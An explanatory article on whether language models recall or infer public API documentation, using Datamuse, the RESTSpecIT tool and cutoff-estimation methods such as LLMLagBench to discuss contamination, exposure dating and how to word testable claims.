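# Testing whether language models have memorised public API documentation

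## How a model can know an API: recall and inference

An application programming interface (API) is the set of calls that a service or software library accepts from other programs. API documentation describes those calls, including their names, the information each one needs and the replies a programmer can expect. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often write correct calls to well-known APIs without being given the documentation. Sometimes they recall documentation they were trained on, and sometimes they infer the call, since API designers follow conventions that make much of a new API guessable to anyone who has seen many others. The difference matters when predicting how a model will do on an unfamiliar API, such as a company's internal one, where inference helps but memory of public documentation does not.

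### A small web API

Datamuse, a free word-finding service, has an API small enough to describe in full. A program asks it for words by sending a request over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. To get adjectives that writers often apply to the ocean, the program sends this to the Datamuse server:

```
GET /words?rel_jjb=ocean
```

GET is the method, the kind of action the program requests. GET reads data, and POST, another common method, usually creates something. `/words` is the route, the path in a web address that identifies one operation of the API. A method and a route together form an endpoint. The query parameters follow the question mark, each with a name and a value. This request has one, `rel_jjb`, with the value `ocean`; adding `&max=10` would limit the list to ten words. The server replies with a list in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and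 each entry contains a word and a score. Datamuse documents two routes, `/words` and an autocompletion service at `/sug`. The table for `/words` has eleven rows of parameters, one of which stands for thirteen codes that begin with `rel_`.

That documentation is a web page for people to read. Many services also publish a specification, a description of the same calls that software can process. The usual format is OpenAPI, which the OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0* defines. A specification is a single structured object in JSON or in YAML, a format that is easier on the eye, and the recommended file name is `openapi.json` or `openapi.yaml`. For the request above, the main part could look like this:

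```yaml
openapi: 3.2.0
info:
  title: Word finder
  version: "1.1"
paths:
  /words:
    get:
      parameters:
        - name: rel_jjb
          in: query
          description: Adjectives often used with this noun
          required: false
          schema:
            type: string
```

Tools can generate reference pages, client code and tests from such a file. The OpenAPI Initiative says the format "removes guesswork in calling a service", but that is true only if somebody has filled it in properly. The specification file on Datamuse's own site is an unfinished template based on a fictional pet shop, and it still describes how to add a pet to the store. Under `/words` it lists two parameters, `tags` and `limit`, that are not on the reference page.

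### How documentation reaches a model

A developer trains a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The date at which the text ends is called the training cutoff. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives 30 September 2025 as the date up to which the developers updated the training text. Cutoffs come in several kinds, and not all are this clear. The model's weights hold whatever it retains from training, and it can't look up documents unless somebody adds a web search or pastes a page into the prompt.

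Web crawls are one way public documentation gets into training text, since they collect the reference pages themselves. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose largest source of code in the first phase of training is a corpus extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The extraction method deliberately keeps the documentation, tutorials, question-and-answer threads and blog posts around the code. The developers selected about 428 billion tokens from this corpus and trained the model on them three times.

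Code repositories are another source. They hold specification files and client libraries, which are packages that let programmers call an API from their own language. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, an open dataset for training code models, covers 173 million GitHub repositories as they stood in August 2025. Its predecessor also included GitHub issues, notebooks and code documentation, according to *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025). Forum answers can be added separately. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes training data that include a compilation from 364 communities of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

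Even a small service like Datamuse has had its documentation copied all over the web. Quickref, an index of Common Lisp software, describes a client library whose code includes the official text for each parameter. Drupal's *Datamuse API*, the page for an add-on to a website-building system, repeats the opening of the official description word for word. API Evangelist's *Datamuse Words API* offers an OpenAPI file that a third party built from public information. The sample code in *BigSexy Poems Uses Angular And The Datamuse API*, a programming tutorial, lists the parameters by name, including `rel_jjb`.

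The tutorial's list also has `rel_rhy` and `rel_nry`, which are missing from the official page. An evaluator who looked only at that page would conclude that no model could have read these two names anywhere. *You Can REST Now* (Decrop, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) classed both as undocumented after its tool, RESTSpecIT, found them with the help of a language model. It is unknown whether that model had seen the tutorial or something like it, but a name can be missing from the official documentation and still appear in the training data.

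Exposure refers to whether a given model could have been trained on a given document, which depends on dates and sources. Leakage means that the training data contains the answers to a test, or material that gives them away. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) use "contamination" for any leakage of evaluation data into training data, and they distinguish cases where only the question leaked from cases where the answer leaked too. In API tests, the answers may have been public for ten years even if the evaluator wrote every question the day before and no other copy of the test exists.

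### Verbatim memory, remembered facts and inference

A model does not necessarily retain the API details in its training data. What it does retain can take two forms. Both count as recall, which means producing an API detail because it was in the training data.

Verbatim memory is the reproduction of a passage word for word. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2024) builds on a testable definition, under which a string is *k*-extractable if it exists in the training data and the model generates it when prompted with the *k* tokens that came before it. The researchers gave models 50 tokens from Python files on GitHub and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 exactly. The code model CodeGen-Mono-16B did so for 47% of the samples. The researchers had picked passages that occurred in at least five files and that a related model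 could already complete, so this figure does not estimate the rate for training data in general. The models memorised documentation at a lower rate than "data carriers" such as dictionaries, which are lists of names and values inside programs. An API specification file is more like a dictionary than like prose, so models may be more likely to memorise it verbatim than to memorise prose documentation, although an experiment on Python files cannot establish this.

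A remembered fact is a detail that a model retains without the wording it was learned from. For example, a model may answer that `rel_jjb` finds adjectives for a noun but be unable to continue the sentence in which Datamuse explains it. Some training methods could encourage this. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes using another model to rewrite web documents into a uniform, structured text before training on them. A reference page rewritten this way would lose its original phrasing but presumably keep its parameter names.

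There is indirect evidence that models hold API details as facts. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, a set of programming tasks that records how common each API is. All the models tested, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o, invented many calls for rare APIs and fewer for common ones. Repetition in the training data could explain this by fixing the details in memory, but so could popular APIs having more conventional names. A correlation with frequency cannot separate the two explanations.

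Inference is producing an API detail that the model was not trained on. The model can work it out from naming conventions, the prompt or the service's replies. Decrop and colleagues expect their tool to work through both recall and inference, because models have picked up knowledge of APIs in training and can make good guesses from the naming conventions and structures that developers repeat. A service's replies can also supply the detail directly. When GitHub returns the first part of a long list, the response header contains the address of the next part, including a parameter such as `page=2`. A model that sees the header can use that address without recalling it or guessing it from naming conventions.

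A model also learns conventions in training, from the documentation of thousands of other APIs, but guessing a detail from those conventions is still inference. An answer is recall only if the particular detail, for the particular API, was in the training data and is the reason for the answer.

### Three parameters

Some API names are much easier to guess from convention than others. The parameter `page`, which requests a numbered portion of a long list, is among the easiest. It appears in GitHub's *About pagination* and in the documentation of WordPress, the publishing software. An Australian government design standard, *Pagination*, requires it in any API that splits its results into pages. A model that has memorised none of an API's documentation will therefore often get this name right.

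The name `per_page`, for the parameter that sets the number of results in each portion, is harder to guess. GitHub and WordPress both use it, but the Australian standard prescribes `limit` and Google's design rules use `page_size`. A model choosing from this short list could reasonably guess `per_page`, but it would be wrong for Datamuse, which has neither `page` nor `per_page` and caps its results with `max`.

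The Datamuse parameter `rel_jjb`, which finds adjectives for a given noun, is hard to guess. In hindsight, `rel` suggests "related" and JJ is a tag that linguists use for adjectives, but the last letter is arbitrary. `rel_jja` does the reverse, finding nouns that a given adjective commonly describes, and nothing in the names shows which is which. A model that answers `rel_jjb` when asked for this parameter by its function, with no other help, has almost certainly seen the name in training. But if the prompt mentions `rel_jja` and what it does, the model could easily guess `rel_jjb`.

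### Why a correct answer does not settle the question

The output does not show whether the model recalled or inferred a name. `per_page` looks the same whether the model is repeating GitHub's documentation, carrying over a convention from WordPress or using a hint in the prompt. Asking the model where it got the name helps little, because its explanation is also generated text, not a record of how it produced the answer.

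A correct answer is stronger evidence of recall when a model would rarely give it without having learned the documentation. As an invented example, suppose that a model which has learned `page` from an API's documentation always names it correctly, and that a model which has not does so 80% of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds in favour of recall by only 1.25. If the figures for `rel_jjb` are 90% and 1%, a correct answer multiplies the odds by 90.

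Mistakes can be just as ambiguous. A model that wrongly lists `limit` as a Datamuse parameter may have followed a common convention, or it may have accurately recalled the pet-shop template on Datamuse's own site.

Published results are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) had models write calls to web APIs without documentation. On tasks taken from real repositories, 47% of the code was correct. Results were worse on synthetic tasks, where the open models wrote only 13% of full calls correctly. The paper attributes the difference to common API patterns "presumably" being in the training data. That may be right, but a model that remembered the APIs should have invented fewer endpoints on the real tasks, and the share of invented endpoints fell only from 31% to 29%. The real tasks may simply have been easier in other ways, and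 scores from a single set of models cannot show which explanation is correct.

An evaluator would like to know how the same model would have answered if the documentation had never been in its training data. Comparing training vintages, or models whose training data end at different dates, can approximate this. A model whose data end before a detail first became public cannot recall it, so it must have inferred whatever it gets right. If recall is at work, a newer model that could have seen the documentation should do better. Ravaut and colleagues call plotting performance against time the most straightforward analysis of this type. They cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on programming problems from before their cutoff when those problems were more prominent on GitHub. They also cite work on code in which performance did not always fall on material from after the cutoff,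 so the absence of a drop does not prove that nothing leaked. The comparison also has to allow for the fact that newer models tend to be better at guessing, and it has to use the date of the detail rather than the date of the page it appears on. The examples in GitHub's pagination guide use an API version dated 10 March 2026, more than five months after the training data of Qwen3-Coder-Next end, but `page` and `per_page` are many years older than that version. Datamuse finalised its current API in December 2016, before the training cutoff of any present-day language model, so `rel_jjb` is a good sign of recall but useless for comparing vintages.

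## Stating the claim: the example of RESTSpecIT

Leakage undermines only some claims about what a model can do with APIs, so an evaluator has to decide which claim to test before choosing a test. Suppose a tool uses a language model to write API specifications. If its makers claim only that it documents well-known public APIs, it does not matter whether the model remembers those APIs' documentation, because users get a correct specification either way. If they claim that it can work out the specification of an API that nobody has documented, a high score on famous APIs is weak evidence, because the model may be relying on remembered documentation that an undocumented API doesn't have.

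The results of RESTSpecIT, the tool that found the undocumented Datamuse parameters, support the first claim much better than the second. Researchers at the University of Namur in Belgium and the University of Luxembourg built it for REST APIs, which are web APIs that follow a common set of design principles. In their 2024 paper, Decrop and colleagues write that the tool works "without prior knowledge of the API". This is true of the user, but the language model may already know a lot about the API. The paper's term "specification inference" is also broader than inference as defined above, because it covers any way of producing a specification that the user has not supplied, including recall.

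### From an API name to a specification

The 2024 version asks the user for the name of an API and a key for access to a language model, GPT-3.5 in the published tests. It then works as follows:

1. The tool asks the model for basic facts about the API, including the addresses of its server and its documentation. It keeps an address only if a request to it succeeds.
2. It sends the server a deliberately invalid request to learn how this API reports errors.
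3. It asks the model for an example of a request. If the request works, it becomes the first "seed". If not, the tool tries three more times and then gives up.
4. It picks a seed and changes it, usually by masking a route or a parameter, or by adding a blank for a new one.
5. It asks the model for values that could fill the blank. For routes, it adds a random whole number from 1 to 100, since many routes contain a record number.
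6. It sends each completed request to the live server and checks the reply.
7. It adds the requests that worked to its seeds, writes their routes and parameters into an OpenAPI file, and returns to step 4.

Decrop and colleagues give a simplified example, here with a line in place of their placeholder:

```
Seed:            /api/books/4?page=1
Masked request:  /api/____/4?page=1
Model's answers: books, characters, houses, author
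```

The tool already has `books`. The server accepts `characters` and `houses`, which become new seeds, and rejects `author`.

The tool accepts a request only if the server returns a success code and the reply is not a web page. If the reply is shorter than 200 characters, it also must not contain "error", "not found", "status" or "invalid". The tool checks the reply because some APIs return a success code even with an error message. The model receives none of these replies, only the next masked request, which the tool has built from one that worked.

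### Recall, convention and trial and error

RESTSpecIT can find a route or parameter because the model recalls it or guesses it from conventions, or because the tool tries enough possibilities for the server to confirm one. Recall and guessing can also combine, since the model may recall one parameter and guess others from its pattern.

Recall is most useful at the start, when the model has to produce a server address and a working request from little more than the API's name, with only a few attempts at each. The model can sometimes produce these by following common conventions instead. In one run on Random User Generator, an API that returns made-up people, the tool used `api.randomuser.me` instead of the documented `randomuser.me/api`. The undocumented address works, and many services put `api.` in front of their domain. A company's internal API may have an address that nobody could guess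 from its name, and the 2024 tool would then stop before finding anything.

The Datamuse results are the best evidence of recall in the paper. In an average run, the tool found 22.4 of the 25 parameters that the researchers counted in the documentation, so it must have found at least ten of the thirteen that begin with `rel_`. Most of these end in a three-letter code. Blind trial and error cannot explain that success, because there are 17,576 possible three-letter codes and the tool sent Datamuse only about 213 requests per run. The tool could have guessed some of the codes from convention, but hardly one as arbitrary as `rel_jjb`, unless the seed already contained a related code.

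The model may nevertheless have memorised the parameter's name without its meaning. Decrop and colleagues list "blue", "funny" and "happy" as valid values that the tool found for `rel_jjb`. That parameter takes a noun and returns adjectives, so these values would suit its counterpart, `rel_jja`. The server's acceptance of them shows only that the requests passed the tool's checks, and a request that returned an empty list would pass too.

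In *Leveraging Natural Language Processing and Data Mining to Augment and Validate APIs*, a plan for doctoral research, Decrop (2024) expects knowledge of APIs to be spread over official documentation, blogs, forums and social networks. The plan presents language models' training on such material as a reason to use them, and the team has never treated that training as a nuisance. The argument is sensible for a tool that gathers public information.

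A model can guess many other parameter names from convention. ReqRes, a practice API for web developers, has only two documented query parameters, one of which is `per_page`. The tool found both in all ten runs, but it also reported an average of 27 parameters that did not belong to the API. A model that proposes this many names has a good chance of including `per_page` even if it has never seen the ReqRes documentation.

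Trial and error makes such guessing far more productive. If each guess independently has a 10% chance of being right, the chance of at least one success in *n* guesses is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 10% for one guess and 88% for twenty. A model's guesses are not independent, since it tends to repeat the same ones, but the tool's score still depends heavily on how many requests it may send. In the 2024 tests, it sent an average of 288 requests per API in each run.

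The order of the search also affects the result. On an API for looking up species from GBIF, a biodiversity data network, the tool used the same model in every run but found 16 of the 20 documented routes in its best run and only 5 in its worst. Decrop and colleagues attribute the spread to how the tool chooses seeds, because 14 of the routes begin with `/species/{id}` and some runs rarely or never explored that branch. The number of routes found is a poor measure of what the model remembers, since it can triple without any change in the model.

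The server can also reject a request when the route is correct. In ten runs, the tool never found the route `/breweries/{id}` in Open Brewery DB, a directory of breweries. It had tried the route with whole numbers as IDs, but the server expects a long string of letters and digits. An evaluator would be wrong to count this as a gap in the model's knowledge.

The tool can also make the opposite mistake, because many servers ignore parameters they do not recognise. The request succeeds, and the tool records the meaningless parameter as real. It reported about 18 such parameters per API on average, against between 12 and 13 documented ones. Server feedback therefore works well for filtering routes but poorly for parameters, unless the tool also checks whether adding the parameter changes the reply. Decrop and colleagues suggest this check as future work.

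To measure what the model contributes, an evaluator has to separate its contribution from the server's. One way is to score the model's first answers before the tool has sent any requests. Another is to replace the model with a fixed list of common API terms and allow the same number of requests. If the list does nearly as well, the model's memory of particular APIs cannot be adding much. The 2024 evaluation includes neither test.

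### What the 2024 results support

Across ten public APIs, with ten runs on each, RESTSpecIT found an average of 85.05% of the documented GET routes and 81.05% of the query parameters. An earlier tool, MutGPT, found an average of 82.49% of routes and 75.10% of parameters, according to a summary on the research group's page *rest api*. Decrop's master's thesis, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Automatically Infer RESTful API Specifications*, introduced MutGPT as needing only an API's name.

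The averages for RESTSpecIT give every API equal weight, regardless of how many routes it has. Datamuse has a perfect score for routes because the tool found one out of one, although the paper's description of the test set lists two. That score counts as much as the score for GBIF, which has twenty routes. When the routes from all the APIs are pooled, the tool found about 78% of them.

The choice of APIs matters more for leakage. Some came from a list of public APIs on GitHub, some from the researchers' own search, and some from ChatGPT's suggestions. An API that a chatbot suggests by name was probably in its training data, and ChatGPT ran on models from the same family as GPT-3.5, the model under test. The selection therefore favours APIs that were already in GPT-3.5's training data. This is a reasonable way to find popular APIs, but it is poorly suited to testing how the tool handles obscure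 ones.

Decrop and colleagues point out that RESTSpecIT produced OpenAPI specifications for APIs that had none. However, nine of the ten APIs had public documentation in another format, from which the researchers took the correct answers. Six were documented in plain text and three in the format of Postman, a program for testing APIs. The tool may have converted memorised documentation into OpenAPI. That would help a programmer who needs an OpenAPI file, but it would not be evidence that the tool can work without the documentation.

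The researchers acknowledged this dependence, warning that GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021 and that the tool might do badly on APIs created later. They added that the model might still guess some details from names and conventions. They did not test either possibility. Their discussion of threats to validity covers software bugs, miscounted documentation, wrong answers from the model and unrepresentative APIs, but not leakage.

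The test also differs from real use. During the evaluation, the program compared the tool's finds with the documentation after each round. Once the tool had found every documented route, it searched only for parameters, and it stopped once it had found everything in the documentation. This comparison is impossible for an API without documentation. It does not raise the share found, but it saves requests and probably prevents some false parameters, so the reported costs and error counts may be lower than they would be for an undocumented API.

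### The undocumented finds

The tool found three undocumented routes and six undocumented parameters that work. Two of the parameters, `rel_rhy` and `rel_nry`, also appear in a programming tutorial, so these findings are not proof of inference.

The GBIF routes raise a similar doubt. The tool found `/species/lookup`, `/species/{id}/identifier` and `/species/{id}/metrics`, none of which was in the documentation the researchers used. A GBIF data analyst told them that the routes still worked but were deprecated, which means that the provider advises against using them and may remove them. Deprecated routes have often appeared in earlier documentation or client code, so the model could have learned these three from there. But all three end in ordinary words that a model might try after seeing `/species/search`, so extrapolation would explain them equally well.

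It is also unclear how the model found the third undocumented Datamuse parameter, `rel_rry`. Given the value "toto", the parameter returns words such as "coco", "logo" and "kyoto". Older material in the model's training data could have described it. The model could also have recalled `rel_rhy` or `rel_nry` and changed a letter, in which case it found the parameter partly by recall and partly by inference.

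Other finds point more clearly to either guessing or memorisation. The Bored API, which suggests things to do, accepts `minparticipants` and `maxparticipants`. Programmers so often put "min" and "max" in front of a quantity that a model could produce both names without having read about them. Random User Generator accepts `lego`, which replaces the usual portraits with pictures of toy figures. No naming convention would lead a model to try `lego`, so it had probably seen the word in connection with this API.

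An evaluator would have to search old versions of the documentation, client libraries and forum posts for an undocumented detail before using it as evidence of inference. Finding nothing would strengthen the evidence, but it could not rule out a copy that has since disappeared. The undocumented details do support the more modest claim that RESTSpecIT can uncover working features missing from the current documentation. A programmer who wants to know that these features exist need not care whether the model remembered them, although a specification that presents deprecated routes as current could mislead.

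### Newer models, the same public APIs

In July 2025 Decrop and colleagues revised the paper and reported higher averages, 88.62% of routes and 89.25% of parameters. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and newer GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Comparing these models is not useful for detecting leakage, even though they come from different periods, because none is known to have been trained without the test APIs' documentation. The APIs are public and old, so their documentation was online before the training data of even the oldest model ended.

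Suppose, using invented figures, that GPT-3.5 found 82% of the parameters and GPT-4.1 found 93%. GPT-4.1 may have memorised more of the documentation, or it may be better at guessing. It may also follow the tool's instructions more reliably, so that more of its proposals reach the server in a usable form. Equal scores would be just as hard to interpret, because both models might remember the APIs equally well, or trial and error might have made up for one model remembering less.

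Comparing these models would be informative if the tests included details first published after September 2021 but before the newer models' training data ended, such as a parameter added to an old API in 2023.

*RESTSpecIT* (Decrop and Devroey, 2026) reports a further improvement, to 94% of routes and 93% of parameters. The paper describes the language model as a "vocabulary of API terms" whose suggestions the tool checks against the server. This description is more careful than saying that the model knows the API, and it fits all three sources of success. The vocabulary could consist of words common to many APIs or names remembered from the one under test.

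The 2026 tool now requires the user to supply both the API's name and its "endpoint", apparently the address of the server. This removes the step at which recall was hardest to replace, and it makes the tool more plausible for a private API, whose owner knows the address. The rise from 85% to 94% of routes may therefore partly reflect the extra input, not only progress in language models.

Using a larger set of public APIs would not solve the problem. In *A Public Benchmark of REST APIs*, Decrop, Eraso Lasso and colleagues (2025) assembled 60 APIs for researchers to share. They rejected APIs that were private, anonymous or undocumented, since other researchers could not use them, and put specifications for the rest on GitHub. Publishing the specifications makes evaluations easier to repeat and compare, but it also puts the answers, in machine-readable form, on a site from which developers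 collect training data. With each new generation of models, the benchmark therefore becomes less suitable for testing inference.

### Wording a claim that can be tested

The results above can support several claims, and leakage affects them differently:

| Claim | Could leakage undermine it? | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool writes accurate specifications for well-known public APIs | No | Comparison with current documentation, counting false entries as well as finds |
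| The tool exposes faults in public APIs | No | Server errors that a person can reproduce |
| The tool works on APIs newer than the model | Yes | APIs first documented after the model's training data end |
| The tool works on APIs that nobody has documented | Yes | APIs the model cannot have read about, such as private ones |
| One model infers API details better than another | Yes | Details that neither model could have seen |

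The second claim is the least vulnerable to concerns about memorisation, because a fault is real however the model came up with the request that exposed it. RESTSpecIT triggered server errors in four of the ten APIs, and the researchers reproduced them by hand.

The first claim is limited to "well-known" APIs. Given the CloudAPIBench results on rare APIs, success on ten popular services does not imply success on every API with a public web page.

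A claim should also specify what the tool receives. *OpenAI for OpenAPI* (2026) presents a specification generator that works from an API's implementation, whereas RESTSpecIT starts from little more than the API's name. On 12 real APIs written in five programming languages, the generator scored above 97% for request parameters on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false entries. Leakage could still help a model trained on the same code, but the generator does not depend on the model's memory for parameter names, because the code it receives contains them. Comparing the two tools' scores would therefore show very little about which model knows more.

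For RESTSpecIT, a testable version of the stronger claim might be: "Given the name and server address of an API first documented after the model's training cutoff, and no more than 300 requests, the tool finds at least 80% of the API's GET routes." The 80% threshold is arbitrary, but this version specifies which APIs count and limits how much the tool can learn from the server. Testing it requires reliable dates for the API's first documentation and the model's training cutoff.

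## Dating the documentation and the models

An exposure table sets the date when each API detail became public against the dates of each model. It has one row per API version and one column per model, and each cell holds one of these entries:

- "Could have seen": the detail was public before the model's training data ended.
- "Could not have seen": the detail became public only after the developer released the model, and the developer has not changed the model since.
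- "Uncertain": the detail became public between the end of the training data and the release, or one of the dates is missing or in dispute.

Each row covers only what was new in that version, because a new version usually repeats most of the previous one. The entries are based only on dates, so "could have seen" does not mean that the page was in the model's training data or that the model retained anything from it.

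### A worked example

The table below covers two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a declared cutoff of 30 September 2024, according to the online leaderboard that Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues keep for *LLMLagBench*, a benchmark of models' cutoffs. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and LLM Reference, a third-party catalogue, dates its announcement to 3 September 2026. Claude Fable 5 has training data up to January 2026 and came out on 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. Its successor has training data up to June 2026 and came out on 1 September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

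Besides the Datamuse and GitHub versions already mentioned, the other two API versions are changes to the Claude API, which programs use to send requests to Anthropic's models. One is an optional request header, `output-300k-2026-03-24`, which lets some models write replies of up to 300,000 tokens to requests sent in batches. The other is the value `updates` for the `display` setting, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Fable 5.1 to provide readable progress reports while the model uses tools.

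| API version | Public from | GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamuse, current version | December 2016 | Could have seen | Could have seen | Could have seen | Could have seen |
| GitHub, `2026-03-10` | 10 March 2026 | Could not have seen | Uncertain | Could have seen | Could have seen |
| Claude API, `output-300k-2026-03-24` | 24 March 2026 | Could not have seen | Uncertain | Could have seen | Could have seen |
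| Claude API, `display: "updates"` | 1 September 2026 | Could not have seen | Could not have seen | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The entries assume the models have not changed since their release and cannot search the web. Claude Fable 5's entries for the two March 2026 versions are uncertain because those versions appeared after its training data ended but more than two months before its release. Anthropic could have used newer material, including documentation of its own API, late in training.

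An evaluator could reasonably change GPT-6 Astra's entry in the bottom row to "could not have seen", because OpenAI almost certainly did not train it on a page that appeared two days before the model was announced. The doubt about Claude Fable 5.1 is more serious, because Anthropic launched the `updates` value together with this model and could have trained it on internal descriptions before publishing any. It helps to write the reason next to each uncertain entry and to decide on any exceptions before looking at the models' scores.

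### The earliest public trace

The two March dates in the table are provisional because they come from the version names. A provider may preview a version before the date in its name, and programmers may discuss it on a forum before the official documentation appears. The relevant date is when a detail first became publicly available anywhere.

A provider's changelog is the natural place to start, but it often records the official launch and not the earlier beta test. Beta pages and announcements to testers may be months older. Client libraries can also appear before the documentation, because programmers need the code on launch day, and package registries record when each version was uploaded. If the provider keeps its specification in a public repository, the commit history shows when each name was added. However, a commit may be older than the file's publication, since a company may write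 the file in private and open the repository later. A capture in a web archive such as the Wayback Machine proves that a page was public by a certain day, but the page may have been online for months before the first capture.

These traces can only move the date earlier. An evaluator can therefore prove that a detail was public by a given date but cannot fully prove that it was not. A claim that a model could not have seen a detail is only as reliable as the search behind it. Searching works well for an unusual string like `rel_jjb` but badly for a common word like `page`, which appears on millions of web pages for unrelated reasons.

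New pages often restate old content. When Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) generated test questions for *LLMLagBench* from dated news articles, an article from April 2022 led to a question about which horse won the 2021 Grand National, and one from February 2022 led to a question about a film role Volodymyr Zelensky had voiced before he became president of Ukraine. They rejected both because a model could have known the answers long before the articles appeared. API documentation has the same problem on a larger scale, but comparing the specification files from before and after a release shows which names are new.

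Some changes reverse an old rule instead of adding a name. Before Claude Fable 5.1, a program could force Claude to use a tool, but the same request to Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error. Reversals can be easier to date than additions because older copies of the documentation contain the opposite rule.

### Release dates and declared cutoffs

A model's release date is easy to find but is a poor guide to when its training data end. GPT-5, for example, came out more than ten months after its declared cutoff. The release date still gives the latest possible date for the training data, at least for models whose weights anyone can download, because weights that have already been downloaded don't change.

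The declared cutoff is closer to what an evaluator needs, but developers do not all mean the same thing by it. Anthropic publishes both a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which is "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable", and a training data cutoff, which is when the data end. The two dates coincide for both Fable models in the table, but they are five months apart for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic gives February 2025 for reliable knowledge, and its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 for the training data. An evaluator who used the February date would wrongly rule out exposure to an API released in May 2025. The training data cutoff is the right date for ruling out exposure, while the reliable knowledge cutoff is a better guide to what the model is likely to know. OpenAI gives a single "knowledge cutoff" for GPT-6 Astra, which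 could mean either date.

Many declared cutoffs give only a month. The cautious reading of "June 2026" is 30 June if the aim is to rule out exposure, and 1 June if the aim is to show that a model could have seen the documentation.

Dates should come from the developer wherever possible. Box's *AWS Claude Fable 5 model card* gives a release date of 1 July 2026, three weeks after the date Anthropic gives. Box sells file storage and offers the model to its customers, so this may be the date the model became available on Box. Asking the model itself is even less reliable. When Pęzik and colleagues asked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b when its knowledge ended, its answer was September 2021, almost three years before its declared cutoff.

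Anthropic lists June 2026 as the cutoff for all four of its current models, from the small Claude Haiku 5.5 to the large Claude Fable 5.2. A table of these four would have nearly identical columns, so a comparison of different cutoffs within the Claude family has to include older models. Those models don't stay available indefinitely, and Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5 running only until 9 June 2027.

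### Finding a cutoff with dated questions

*LLMLagBench* estimates cutoffs from models' answers, without relying on developers' declared dates. Pęzik and colleagues at the University of Lodz sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model turn them into about 8,400 candidate questions. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could have known before the news broke. One question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

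Each model answers every question and is told to write "I don't know" if it does not know the answer. A second language model compares the answers with the correct ones and scores each 0, 1 or 2. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

The researchers then put the scores in order of date and look for change points, dates at which the average shifts abruptly. They use an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which splits the series into segments so as to make a total cost as small as possible. In the usual version for finding shifts in an average, the cost is

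Σ (score − average of its segment)² + β × (number of change points)

where β is a penalty that stops the algorithm from adding a change point for every small wobble. Take the invented scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. As a single segment they have an average of 1, and the squared differences add up to 6. With a change point in the middle, the averages are 1.75 and 0.25 and the squared differences add up to only 1.5. The split saves 4.5, so the algorithm makes it if β is smaller than that.

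The resulting dates, which are the detected cutoffs, sometimes match the declared ones and sometimes miss them by many months:

| Model | Declared cutoff | Detected change points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | June 2024, October 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
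| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | August 2022, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (version 0125) | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

The last change point is usually the one to compare with the declared cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that earlier ones may reflect separate stages of training, such as a first round of data ending in early 2023 and a smaller top-up later. That may be true of some models, but models from nine companies have a change point in the second half of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same fortnight. The questions may instead get harder from that date, or the web may hold less text about later events.

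A model's knowledge often declines gradually before its cutoff. On the leaderboard of Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 has an average score of 1.50 for events of December 2024, 0.62 for February 2025 and zero for June 2025, although its declared cutoff is in August. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for months, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered. Tutorials and forum answers about new API features also accumulate over time. If a feature appeared only a few weeks before a cutoff, an entry of "could have seen" is therefore correct but weak evidence that the model saw it, and the model's failure to recall it means little. This applies to the March 2026 entries for GPT-6 Astra.

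GPT-3.5 Turbo's declared cutoff is too early, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The model's monthly scores average 0.93 for events from October 2021 to April 2022, all after that cutoff, and fall to 0.18 in May 2022. An evaluator who trusted the declared date would have assumed the model could not have seen an API from early 2022. Decrop and colleagues relied on the same date for RESTSpecIT, and if they used a version like this one, the true cutoff was more than half a year later.

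A detected cutoff is a good reason to move the boundary only if it falls after the declared one, because a model can have seen material and still fail to show it. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the questions after its last change point, and some developers train their models to decline questions about recent events. Detected cutoffs can also vary with model size. Google declares August 2024 for both the 27-billion-parameter and the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but the detected cutoffs are May 2024 for the larger and January 2024 for the smaller. The estimates also shift between runs. For gpt-oss-20b, the estimate is July 2023 in the paper and September on the leaderboard.

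### Why cutoffs differ by source

A model's knowledge of API documentation may end at a different date from its knowledge of news. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single model can have different cutoffs for different sources. It defines a model's "effective cutoff" for a source as the date of the version of that source that the model matches most closely.

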